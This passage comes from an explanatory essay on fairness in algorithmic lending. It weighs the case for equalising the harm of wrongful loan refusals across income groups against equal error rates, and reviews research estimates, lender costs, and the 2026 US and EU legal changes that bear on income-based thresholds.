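So even the view that need strengthens a claim does not lead to equalized financial impact. With more than about 1,208 loans, the lender cannot keep applicants' chances exactly proportional to their claims without leaving some money unlent, because no applicant's chance can exceed 100 per cent. Broome can accept that the lender should lend the money anyway, since he treats fairness as only one reason among others.

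Whether unequal harm is unfair depends on whether need strengthens a person's claim to a loan. Suppose a bank has money for one more loan and two applicants who are certain to repay. One needs to repair the car that gets her to work, and the other wants a better kitchen. If the bank tosses a coin and the second applicant wins, most people would think the money went to the wrong person, but they may disagree about whether the first was wronged. If ability to repay is the only source of a claim, she had an equal chance and the outcome is merely worse. If need also counts, she had the stronger claim, and the coin toss was unfair to her because it gave both applicants the same chance.

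The case for ignoring need is that a loan is a commercial exchange. A baker who sells out of bread does not wrong a hungry customer by having served a less hungry one first. This argument fits a small lender in a market with many others, where a refused applicant can try elsewhere. It fits less well when one bank serves a whole town, because its decisions then determine whether people can borrow at all. A government that sets up a loan fund for people in hardship has made need part of the reason for lending, so choosing at random between applicants with greater and lesser need would defeat the fund's purpose.

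### Equal errors, equal stakes and equal harm

The consequences of a decision can themselves be unequal. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, treat this as a separate issue from error rates. They define the stakes as the difference to a person between a favourable and an unfavourable decision, and call it equal stakes when this difference is the same in every group. They also assume that people adapt to how an institution will judge them. In their model, a person complies with a requirement if

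cost of complying ≤ stakes × (true positive rate − false positive rate).

The model suits conduct that people can still change, such as paying bills on time to earn a good credit score. Suppose a lender approves 80 per cent of people who pay on time and 30 per cent of those who do not, in both groups, and the stakes are 2 for everyone. People then pay on time if it costs them no more than the stakes times the difference in approval rates, or 2 × 0.5 = 1. Suppose also that these costs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and average 0 in the richer group and 1 in the poorer. Then 84 per cent of the richer group pay on time, but only 50 per cent of the poorer group do. Among approved applicants, 93 per cent of the richer group and 73 per cent of the poorer group pay on time.

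Under the usual impossibility result, the lender cannot equalise both error rates and these shares while the groups behave differently. Penn and Patty show that it can if it changes the stakes. Raising the stakes to 4 for the poorer group doubles the cost that its members will accept, so 84 per cent of them pay on time, as in the other group, and 93 per cent of approved applicants in each group pay on time. When one group faces systematically higher costs, as here, unequal stakes are the only way to get this result without giving up equal error rates. In other cases all the criteria can be compatible.

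The remedy makes the harm less equal. With a false negative rate of 20 per cent in both groups, people who pay on time lose an average of 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 units in the richer group and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 in the poorer. A lender that achieved this by making refusal more painful for poor people would satisfy two popular fairness criteria by doing what Ramnarayan objects to.

The lender in Ramnarayan's case does not choose the stakes, which differ because its applicants' incomes differ. Equal false negative rates guarantee equal harm if the stakes are also equal. When the stakes differ, a lender that makes any mistakes has to choose between equal rates and equal harm.

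Which consequences count as "identical" is also open to dispute. Penn and Patty mention penalties scaled to income as a familiar case of different consequences for the same decision. A fine of ten days' income is about $685 for someone who earns $25,000 a year and $3,288 for someone who earns $120,000. With logarithmic utility, both people lose the same amount of well-being. People who think such fines are fairer than a flat $1,000 fine accept that equal treatment can depend on how much a loss hurts. But they need not accept unequal false negative rates, because every offender still faces the same standard of proof.

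### Who should correct unequal incomes

Banks did not cause most of the inequality that makes loan refusals hurt poorer people more, so one might leave that inequality to the government, which can tax the rich and give money to the poor. Hedden gives the example of a city that charges drivers to enter at busy times, which takes a larger share of a poor driver's income. The city could keep the charge and cut taxes for low earners, rather than abandon the charge or add complicated exemptions.

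Lending below the profitable threshold can be a wasteful way to help poorer borrowers. In the earlier example in which default costs a borrower $20, their threshold fell to 72 per cent. On a loan at that threshold, the lender expects to lose $6.80, while the borrower expects to gain 0.72 × $10 − 0.28 × $20 = $1.60. If a government instead took $6.80 from the lender and gave it to the borrower, the borrower would gain more than four times as much. Thresholds that rise with income could also discourage people from earning more, as redistributive taxes do.

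The argument is weaker when the lender only has to decide whom to refuse. If two applicants are equally likely to repay and there is money for only one, lending to the poorer one costs the lender nothing extra. A lender also cannot defend a harmful policy by pointing to a transfer that the government has not made.

Kasy and Abebe (2020), in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, object to judging a decision apart from the inequality around it. They argue that the usual fairness criteria accept any inequality that "merit" justifies, where merit is whatever the decision-maker wants to predict. Under these criteria, a lender that predicted repayment perfectly and maximised its profit would be fair by definition, however unequal the results.

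One of their examples concerns a subsidy for hiring members of a disadvantaged group. There are four workers, one productive and one unproductive from each group. The two from the advantaged group start with an income of 1, the other two start with nothing, and a job adds 1. With the subsidy, an employer hires everyone except the unproductive member of the advantaged group, so the incomes are 2, 1, 1 and 1. Without it, the employer hires only the two productive workers, and the incomes are 2, 1, 1 and 0. Ending the subsidy makes hiring fairer by the standard of predictive parity, because everyone hired is now productive, but it makes incomes more unequal. The two cases are not quite comparable, though, because the subsidy also creates a third job and somebody has to pay for the subsidy.

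Kasy and Abebe found a similar conflict in data on COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict reoffending. They estimated what would happen if black defendants' risk scores were a point lower and white defendants' a point higher. The gap in average jail time would be about 12 days instead of 23, but the scores would be further from predictive parity. With perfect predictions, predictive parity would hold exactly and the gap would still be 23 days. These estimates assume that the scores are as good as random among defendants with the same recorded characteristics, which Kasy and Abebe call a strong assumption.

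Their argument supports favouring poorer applicants, but it doesn't specifically support equalising harm between groups. They judge a decision by how it changes inequality in the whole population, including within groups. A bank that harmed men and women equally but refused only the poorest of each would do badly by that standard.

Green (2022), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, also criticises fairness tests that cover only the moment of decision, calling them "formal". This criticism partly applies to equalized financial impact. A lender that never made a mistake would satisfy that test, but if past discrimination had left fewer members of one group able to repay, the lender's accurate decisions would pass that disadvantage on.

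Green recommends two kinds of reform. One reduces disparities that exist before the decision, such as differences in schooling that affect who can get into college. The other makes an unfavourable decision less damaging, for instance by creating good careers for people without degrees. In lending, the first might mean higher wages or help building a credit history. The second might mean emergency grants, or buses that let people reach work without borrowing to buy a car.

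Making refusals less damaging would lower the harm weight directly. If better buses halved the harm of a refusal for applicants on $25,000, their weight would fall from 4.8 to 2.4. At a false negative rate of 20 per cent, the harm to 1,000 qualified applicants would fall from 960 units to 480 with no extra loans. That would still exceed the richer group's 200 units, but the lender could close the gap with a smaller difference in false negative rates.

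This doesn't settle what a bank should do while the buses are not running. The government is better placed to reduce inequality, and a bank has no general duty to make its customers' incomes more equal. But a bank chooses its threshold and can foresee whom its mistakes will hurt most, so it is responsible for that choice even if the poverty that makes its mistakes more harmful is not its fault.

### The richer applicant's complaint

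Suppose the lender requires an 80 per cent chance of repayment from the poorer group and 90 per cent from the richer one. An engineer on $120,000 and a care worker on $25,000 each have an 85 per cent chance of repaying. The lender approves the care worker and refuses the engineer, who would have repaid. The engineer complains that she did nothing wrong, was as good a risk as the care worker, and lost the loan because other people in her group are rich.

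If a lender refuses an applicant only to make the two groups' false negative rates match, and nobody else gets a loan as a result, it has no good justification to give her. This is levelling down, because the refusal leaves her worse off and improves only a statistic.

The lender has a much better answer to the engineer if it had money for only one of the two applicants. It had to refuse someone creditworthy, and the care worker would have lost 4.8 times as much. The engineer would probably prefer this policy herself if she did not know which of the two she was going to be. The lender can also say that it gave her loss its full weight and that the care worker's loss was larger, without regarding the engineer as less trustworthy or less important.

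This answer proves more than Ramnarayan wants, because comparing one person's loss with another's leads to refusing only richer applicants. In the earlier division of 400 refusals, equal harm meant refusing 69 people from the poorer group while 669 from the richer one got loans. Each of the 69 could make the same argument to any of the 669 that the lender made to the engineer. To stop at equal harm, the lender has to say that the richer group has already borne its share. That makes sense only if groups as well as individuals can have claims to fairness, which Hedden does not find obvious.

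A poor member of the richer group has a more serious complaint. Suppose another care worker also earns $25,000 and has an 85 per cent chance of repaying, but belongs to the group with the 90 per cent threshold. The lender refuses him, although a refusal hurts him as much as it would hurt the first care worker. Harm cannot justify treating them differently, because they differ only in their group. The lender could avoid this problem by setting thresholds by income instead. The engineer would still lose her loan, but at least it would be because of her own circumstances. However, the total harm in the two groups might no longer be equal, so the lender would be protecting poorer people rather than balancing groups.

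### Whether an algorithm can be unfair at all

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2026) doubts that any of these criteria can show whether a lender is fair. Narayanan, a computer scientist who co-wrote the textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, now thinks fairness belongs to the whole system of people, rules and institutions that makes a decision. He argues that an algorithm's statistics are only loosely connected to what happens to people. In his view, they can alert an auditor to a problem, but nobody should treat them as constraints to satisfy.

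Narayanan partly supports Ramnarayan, because Narayanan criticises the common assumption that a decision has the same value for everyone. Software might predict that two students will leave college, one because she is struggling and the other because he wants to start a company with investors' money. Counselling would help the first student far more.

Narayanan also stresses protections that no error rate measures, such as an explanation of the decision and a chance to appeal. These could matter a great deal to poorer applicants. If half of the 200 people wrongly refused in the poorer group appealed successfully, the harm would fall from 960 to 480 units with no change to the model or the threshold. But appeals cost money, and people with little time or confidence may not use them.

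Narayanan thinks scholars cannot say how far a company must go to offset inequality. In 2016 reporters found that white residents of American cities were more than twice as likely as black residents to live where Amazon offered free same-day delivery. Amazon said it had chosen the areas for cost and efficiency. Narayanan considers the result unjust, but he thinks the public should decide, through democratic politics, how much of a country's past injustice one company should have to repair. He argues that a philosopher can construct a criterion to justify almost any degree of correction, and that people who never agreed to it will resist.

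That objection is strong against a bank that quietly chooses an η of 2 and refuses richer applicants accordingly, but weaker against harm weights that a legislature has debated or a public loan fund has published. A bank that waits for a public decision still has to set a threshold in the meantime, so leaving the matter to politics does not make the status quo neutral. Narayanan wants more attempts to measure how much decisions harm people. He praises a survey that asked Americans to choose between spending time in jail and being the victim of a crime, which suggested that courts detain far too many people before trial. A similar survey could ask people at different incomes what they would give up to avoid being refused a loan, which would give voters a better basis for debate than a formula.

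## Using harm weights in a real lending model

Ramnarayan showed how a lender could apply harm weights by adapting a procedure that Hardt and colleagues designed for equal false negative rates. The mathematics is fairly simple, but it is harder for a lender to find out which refused applicants would have repaid and to stay within the law.

### From income bands to a lending rule

The lender first rescales the harm weights so that the largest is 1. It then chooses a tolerance, ε, and sorts incomes into about 1/ε bands, so that the weights within a band differ by at most ε. Everyone in a band gets the highest weight in that band. Suppose the weights are proportional to 1/income, and the lender gives everyone below $10,000 the same weight as someone on $10,000. With ε = 0.1 there are ten bands. The lowest ends at about $11,100, one of the middle bands runs from $25,000 to $33,300, and the highest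 covers everyone above $100,000. An applicant on $25,000 gets a weight of 0.4 and one on $120,000 gets 0.1, so the ratio between their weights is 4 instead of the exact 4.8.

Next, the lender treats the income band as a protected feature, like the group. For each combination of group and band, it measures how many qualified and unqualified applicants its existing model approves. It then searches for the new rule whose errors cost the least while causing the same expected harm in every group. The new rule may use only the old model's decision, the group and the band. Two groups and ten bands give 20 combinations, and each needs two probabilities: the chance of approving someone the old model approved, and the chance of approving someone it refused. Choosing these probabilities is a linear programme, which a computer can solve quickly.

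Suppose one combination contains 100 qualified and 50 unqualified applicants, and the old model approved 80 of the qualified applicants and 15 of the unqualified ones. If the new rule also approves 40 per cent of those refused, chosen at random, it adds 8 people who will repay and 14 who will not. A lender that still has the original credit scores can do better by lowering the threshold for that combination, which approves the refused applicants who look most likely to repay.

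Ramnarayan proved that if two groups' harms are equal when calculated with the banded weights, their true harms differ by at most 2ε, because rounding the weights changes each group's harm by at most ε. With ten bands, this limit is 0.2, which is too loose to be useful. On the rescaled weights, a lender with a false negative rate of 20 per cent for every group causes an average harm of 0.08 among applicants on $25,000 and 0.017 among those on $120,000. The difference of 0.063 is already well within the limit.

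The same construction gives a tighter bound. Rounding only raises the weights, and it matters only for people who are wrongly refused, so the error cannot exceed ε times the higher of the two false negative rates. If neither rate is above 20 per cent, the error is at most 0.02 with ten bands and 0.002 with a hundred.

More bands require more data. With two groups and a hundred bands, a lender would need 200,000 qualified applicants to have 1,000 in each combination. Even then, its estimate of a 20 per cent false negative rate in any one combination would have a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points.

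Ramnarayan did not work out how much accuracy the lender would lose if harm weights fall as income rises. He left that to future work, but warned that the loss could be very large in many cases. If every refusal does equal harm, the problem is the one Hardt and colleagues solved, and their guarantee applies.

### A perverse solution

The most profitable way for a bank to equalise harm can hurt poor people in the richer group. Ben-Porat, Sandomirskiy and Tennenholtz (2019), in *Protecting the Protected Group*, worked out the most profitable rule for a bank that must give two groups equal average welfare. Applied to harm weights, this rule makes the bank act as if it earned a bonus for approving qualified applicants in the group that suffers more and paid a penalty for approving them in the other group, both in proportion to the applicant's harm weight.

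Suppose a bank gains 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 4 on a default, so that it would normally approve anyone with at least an 80 per cent chance of repaying. The two groups have equally many qualified applicants, and the bonus or penalty is equal to the exact harm weight, 0.4 at $25,000 and 0.083 at $120,000. The thresholds become:

| Applicant's income | Poorer group | Richer group |
|---|---|---|
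| **$25,000** | 74% | 87% |
| **$120,000** | 79% | 81% |

The poorer members of the richer group face the highest threshold because the bank has to equalise the two groups' harms, and refusing these people raises the richer group's harm most per dollar of lost profit. Ramnarayan's optimisation does not prevent this. A lender can avoid it by leaving the richer group's threshold unchanged and closing the gap only by approving more applicants in the poorer group, or by setting thresholds by income alone.

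### Refused applicants who would have repaid

Every step so far requires false negative rates, which the lender can only estimate. One way to estimate them is to look at how refused applicants handled other debts. In *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All*, a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Meursault, Moulton and colleagues (2022) counted people as creditworthy if they did not fall 90 days behind on any account over two years, and assumed that they would have treated a new loan the same way. But someone who manages a small credit card bill might not manage a car loan on top of it. The method also leaves out people with no credit file, such as recent immigrants.

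A lender can instead approve a random sample of the applicants it would normally refuse. Suppose its usual rule approves 50,000 people, of whom 45,000 repay, and refuses another 10,000. It lends to 500 of those 10,000, chosen at random, and 300 repay. About 6,000 of the 10,000 are then qualified, so the usual rule's false negative rate is 6,000 out of 51,000 qualified applicants, or 11.8 per cent, with a margin of error of less than one percentage point. If the lender earns $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default, the experiment costs it $50,000.

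The cost rises quickly if the lender wants the rate for each income band. Splitting the 500 loans across 20 combinations of group and band leaves 25 in each, so the estimated share of refused applicants who would repay is uncertain by about 19 percentage points either way. Sampling only borderline applicants, as the trials in South Africa and Manila did, is cheaper and safer, but it cannot measure a false negative rate because it leaves out people with very poor scores, some of whom would also have repaid.

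Lenders may not know which group an applicant belongs to either. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (*Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, 2025) audited an American online lending platform that had to infer applicants' race from their surnames and addresses, and their sex from their first names. Income is usually on the application form, but a rule that favours low incomes gives people just above the limit of an income band a reason to report slightly less.

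### When the weights are wrong

The weights are uncertain, and Ben-Porat and colleagues showed that a fairness rule based on the wrong weights can hurt the group it is supposed to help. In their example, a bank gains 1 unit on a repaid loan and loses 2 on a default, so it approves applicants with more than a two-thirds chance of repaying.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| **Chance of repaying** | 75% for two thirds of applicants, 25% for the rest | 100% for one third of applicants, 0% for the rest |
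| **Approved by an unrestricted bank** | 67% | 33% |
| **False negative rate** | 14% | 0% |
| **Approved under equal false negative rates** | 67% | 29% |

A regulator who requires equal false negative rates assumes that only loans to people who will repay do any good. On that assumption, group A is worse off. The bank could comply by lending to A's bad risks, but it loses less by turning away one in seven of B's good customers. If loans benefit everyone equally, whether or not they repay, group B was already worse off before the rule, and the rule has made its position worse.

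Ben-Porat and colleagues proved that this cannot happen if the assumed and the true values agree on which group is worse off before the rule takes effect. Their theorem is about the benefits of loans, but the same reasoning applies to the harm of refusals. A lender that is unsure about η can therefore usually still identify the right group. A single threshold usually gives a poorer group the higher false negative rate, and if each refusal also does more harm there, almost any weights that fall with income will identify that group as worse off.

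An inaccurate harm weight can lead a lender to favour the wrong group when the group harmed more by each refusal is wrongly refused less often. Suppose the lender wrongly refuses 10 per cent of a poorer group and 30 per cent of a richer one, and a refusal is four times as harmful in the poorer group. The average harm is then 0.4 in the poorer group and 0.3 in the richer one. A lender that thinks a refusal is only twice as harmful in the poorer group calculates 0.2 and 0.3, concludes that the richer group suffers more, and starts refusing more poor applicants.

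The theorem allows for some error in the harm weights. If each weight could be wrong by a factor of up to m in either direction, the group with the greater measured harm certainly suffers more when its measured harm is more than m² times the other group's. In the example of 960 and 200 units, the ratio is 4.8, which is more than 2², so the poorer group would still suffer more even if all the weights were wrong by a factor of two.

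But the guarantee only compares how the poorer group fares with how it would fare under an unrestricted bank. A lender that exaggerates the weights can still refuse far too many richer applicants. The proof also assumes that a loan is good on average for every kind of borrower, so the guarantee does not apply when defaults are harsh enough to make extra lending harmful.

### What it costs the lender

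Meursault and colleagues estimated the cost of the more modest goal of equal false negative rates. Using American credit records from 2000 to 2021, they compared people in lower-income neighbourhoods with everyone else. A neighbourhood counted as lower-income if its median income was less than 80 per cent of the surrounding area's. With a single threshold, their best model approved 85 per cent of creditworthy people in lower-income neighbourhoods and 91 per cent elsewhere, although it did not use location. Lowering the threshold only in the lower-income neighbourhoods closed the gap without refusing any more people elsewhere. This reduced simulated profit, measured as the number of repaid loans minus four times the number of defaults, by about 0.6 per cent.

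The rule also increased the share of residents of lower-income neighbourhoods who were approved and then defaulted, from 2.3 to 4.1 per cent. The share who were approved and repaid reportedly rose from 58.6 to 68.2 per cent. This second increase seems too large, because closing a gap of about 6 points cannot add more than that. It would also mean that profit went up, since the 9.6-point rise in repaid loans is more than four times the 1.8-point rise in defaults. If the true increase was at most 6 points, there were no more than about 3.3 additional repaid loans for each additional default. Borrowers then lost on balance if a default harmed them more than 3.3 times as much as a repaid loan helped them.

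Equalising harm would cost more than equalising false negative rates. If a wrongful refusal were twice as harmful in the lower-income neighbourhoods, their false negative rate would have to fall from 15 per cent to 4.5 per cent instead of 9, and each further reduction would bring in riskier borrowers. The study did not test this. It also had no data on people's incomes, so the lower threshold benefited wealthy residents of poor neighbourhoods but not poor residents of wealthy ones.

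A lender that adopts a better model may be able to equalize false negative rates and still earn more than before. On a scale where the best model earned 1,000 without restrictions, it earned just under 995 with equal false negative rates. An older statistical method with a single threshold earned just under 990. A lender that made both changes together would therefore keep about half of the added profit from its new model.

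*Profits and Social Impacts* found a similar split among lenders in South Africa, the Philippines and Bosnia. Two of the three could have raised their average profit margin on loans by 7 to 9 percentage points by using machine learning to choose more profitable customers, but this would have excluded more women and more lower-income households. If the lenders had kept the number of borrowers in each fifth of the income distribution roughly the same, and used machine learning only to choose among applicants with similar incomes, the gain would have been about half as large. The difference suggests that protecting poorer applicants can cost a lender several points of margin, though it doesn't measure false negatives, since a lender can keep its income mix steady and still refuse many good applicants. The effect of the targeting on borrowers' incomes was too uncertain to tell whether the excluded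 households would have gained from the loans.

### Scores that predict well-being

A lender that approves people at random can estimate what loans do for them and skip the harm weights. *Credit Scores That Prioritize Customer Welfare*, a 2023 paper, used 1,618 customers from the Nigerian trial of small phone loans to predict two things from an applicant's credit score: the lender's profit, and the loan's effect on the applicant's well-being. The lender then approves the loan if

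(1 − θ) × predicted profit + θ × predicted gain in well-being ≥ 0,

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the importance it gives to well-being. At θ = 0.1, the lender accepts a loss of one unit of profit for every nine units of well-being, with both on standardised scales.

Predicted profit rose with the credit score, while the clearest gains in well-being were among people with low scores, whom the lender would normally refuse. With θ = 0.1, the lender lost 0.1 per cent of its profit and customers' average well-being improved by 11 per cent. When the lender lost 1 per cent of its profit, well-being improved by about 61 per cent. But raising θ further, to 0.5, cut profit by another 27 per cent.

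The percentages are less impressive than they sound. The average effect on well-being was negative under the profit-maximising policy, so an 11 per cent improvement may only mean slightly less harm. The survey also took place before many borrowers had repaid.

Unlike Ramnarayan's, this approach needs no value of η and no estimate of who would have repaid, and it counts the harm of defaults as well as the benefits of repaid loans. But it uses only the credit score, so it treats rich and poor applicants with the same score alike, and it does nothing to equalise harm between groups. A lender with a much larger trial could add income to the prediction.

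### What the law allows

American law allows a lender to consider income but not to set different thresholds by race or sex. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits lenders from treating applicants less favourably because of race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, because they receive public assistance, or because they have exercised their rights under consumer credit law. Regulation B, which implements the act, does not include income in this list (Lexaris' copy, *12 CFR Part 1002*), so a lower threshold for everyone on a low income is not in itself discrimination under the regulation. A lender that ran Ramnarayan's optimisation with racial groups would break the law, because two people with the same income and score could get different decisions because of their race.

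The prohibition applies even when using race or sex would make a model more accurate. Coots and colleagues found that loans to women earned the platform 9.1 per cent a year and loans to men 8.3 per cent, apparently because a model that ignored sex overestimated the risk of lending to women. Including sex and race would have corrected such errors but violated fair lending law.

Several refinements of the harm weight raise problems under the same list of protected characteristics. Giving older applicants less weight would disadvantage them because of their age. Using a spouse's income to lower a married woman's weight could count as discrimination by marital status. A lender also cannot give less weight to the needs of people on benefits on the grounds that the state supports them, though it can treat $15,000 in benefits like $15,000 in wages.

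The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) substantially changed Regulation B in a rule issued on 22 April 2026. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removed the "effects test" and declared that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral policy can be illegal because of its unequal effects. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, says the rule took effect on 21 July and notes that the CFPB expected some consumers to face greater barriers to credit.

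Coots and colleagues explain that courts had accepted only creditworthiness as a justification for unequal effects, so a lender could not have defended thresholds based on harm weights by arguing that refusals hurt poor people more. The new rule removes that legal risk under the act, but also one of the main legal reasons for lenders to examine whom they refuse.

Meursault and colleagues had thought that separate thresholds might be legal under special purpose credit programmes, which the act permits for people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. Until 2026 these programmes could openly favour a racial group. Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that for-profit lenders may no longer use certain protected characteristics to define who qualifies, which the CFPB lists as race, colour, national origin and sex. PYMNTS's *CFPB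 Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers* (2026) reported in June that the bureau had withdrawn its earlier guidance on the programmes. Volkova's *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance* (2026) reported that seven federal agencies rescinded a statement in August that had encouraged them. A programme that selects people by low income uses none of the four characteristics on the CFPB's list.

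The rule may not last. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged it in federal court on 29 October, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from an organisation representing them. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* calls this the second such case.

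States have their own laws too. Smith (2026) reported in *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* that fourteen attorneys general had promised in September to keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending. New Jersey has adopted a disparate-impact rule. Romero (2026) reported in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* the industry's complaint that the rule pushes lenders towards decisions based on race. Thresholds based on income might narrow some racial gaps without using race.

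The European Union regulates credit scoring more closely but does not prescribe a measure of fairness either. Its 2024 AI Act classifies software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk and sets requirements for its data quality, documentation and human oversight. EU law also prohibits indirect discrimination by race or sex, the counterpart of disparate impact, unless the lender can justify it.

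The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states must apply from 20 November 2026, affects harm weights more directly. It allows a lender to grant a consumer loan only if the lender's assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay as agreed, which limits how far the lender can lower the threshold for anyone. The directive also prohibits discrimination on the grounds listed in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which include property. A richer applicant might use this to challenge a threshold that rises with wealth, but the directive allows different conditions when objective criteria justify them.

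### Making refusals less harmful

A lender can also reduce harm by offering a smaller loan, without changing its model or threshold. Suppose an applicant with a 75 per cent chance of repaying asks for $5,000 at 20 per cent interest. The lender earns $1,000 if the loan is repaid and loses $5,000 if it is not, so its expected loss is $500. If it lends $1,000 instead, its expected loss is only $100. The borrower also has less to repay, and a good record on the first loan can justify a larger one. At the Nigerian lender, customers who repaid on time became eligible for larger loans.

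How much a smaller loan helps depends on what the money is for. In an emergency it may do nearly as much good as a large one, as the Nigerian trial suggests, but it does little for someone who needs the full price of a car. A lender that counts every small offer as an approval could report a low false negative rate while most of the harm remained. American rules make this easy to overlook, because under Regulation B, offering a smaller loan is not an "adverse action" if the applicant accepts it.

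Unlike a lower threshold, a second review gives the lender more information about the people it refused. In the opening example, the lender refused 300 people, 160 of whom would have repaid. Suppose its staff check the bank statements of all 300 and approve half of those 160 and a tenth of the other 140. The lender would then make 94 more loans, of which 80 would be repaid and 14 would default. If it lowered its threshold instead, and 60 per cent of the newly approved people repaid, it would have to accept 53 defaults to get the same 80 repaid loans. At $50 a file, the review would cost $15,000, or about $190 for each wrongful refusal it corrected. It would cut the final false negative rate from 20 to 10 per cent, although the model's own errors would be unchanged.

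A lender that is reluctant to use harm weights in the decision itself could still use them to choose which files staff review first. If staff can review only some of the files, they could start with those where the harm weight multiplied by the chance of finding a mistake is highest. An applicant on $25,000 with a 10 per cent chance of a mistake being found (4.8 × 0.1 = 0.48) would then come before one on $120,000 with a 30 per cent chance (1 × 0.3 = 0.3). The richer applicant might wait longer but would face the same standard. The CFPB's official interpretation of Regulation B, in a version from before the April rule, lets lenders supplement a credit score with staff's judgement of an applicant's credit report or cash flow. The EU directive goes further by giving consumers a right to human review when a lender assesses them automatically.

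Subsidised credit moves the cost from the lender to a government or charity. If a public fund covers half of the lender's loss on the $5,000 loan, the lender breaks even at a 71 per cent chance of repayment instead of 83, and the applicant with a 75 per cent chance gets the whole amount. The fund can expect to pay $625, which covers the $500 the lender would otherwise expect to lose and leaves it an expected profit of $125. A guarantee also gives the lender less reason to check applicants carefully, and it does not help borrowers who default unless the fund also forgives part of their debt.

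For urgent needs, a small loan is probably the cheapest of these remedies. A second review is better for people whose records make them look riskier than they are, such as immigrants with no local credit history, because more information can show that they are good risks. Public money makes the most sense for people who are risky but would gain a great deal from a loan for a large purchase, since neither a smaller loan nor a second review would solve their problem.
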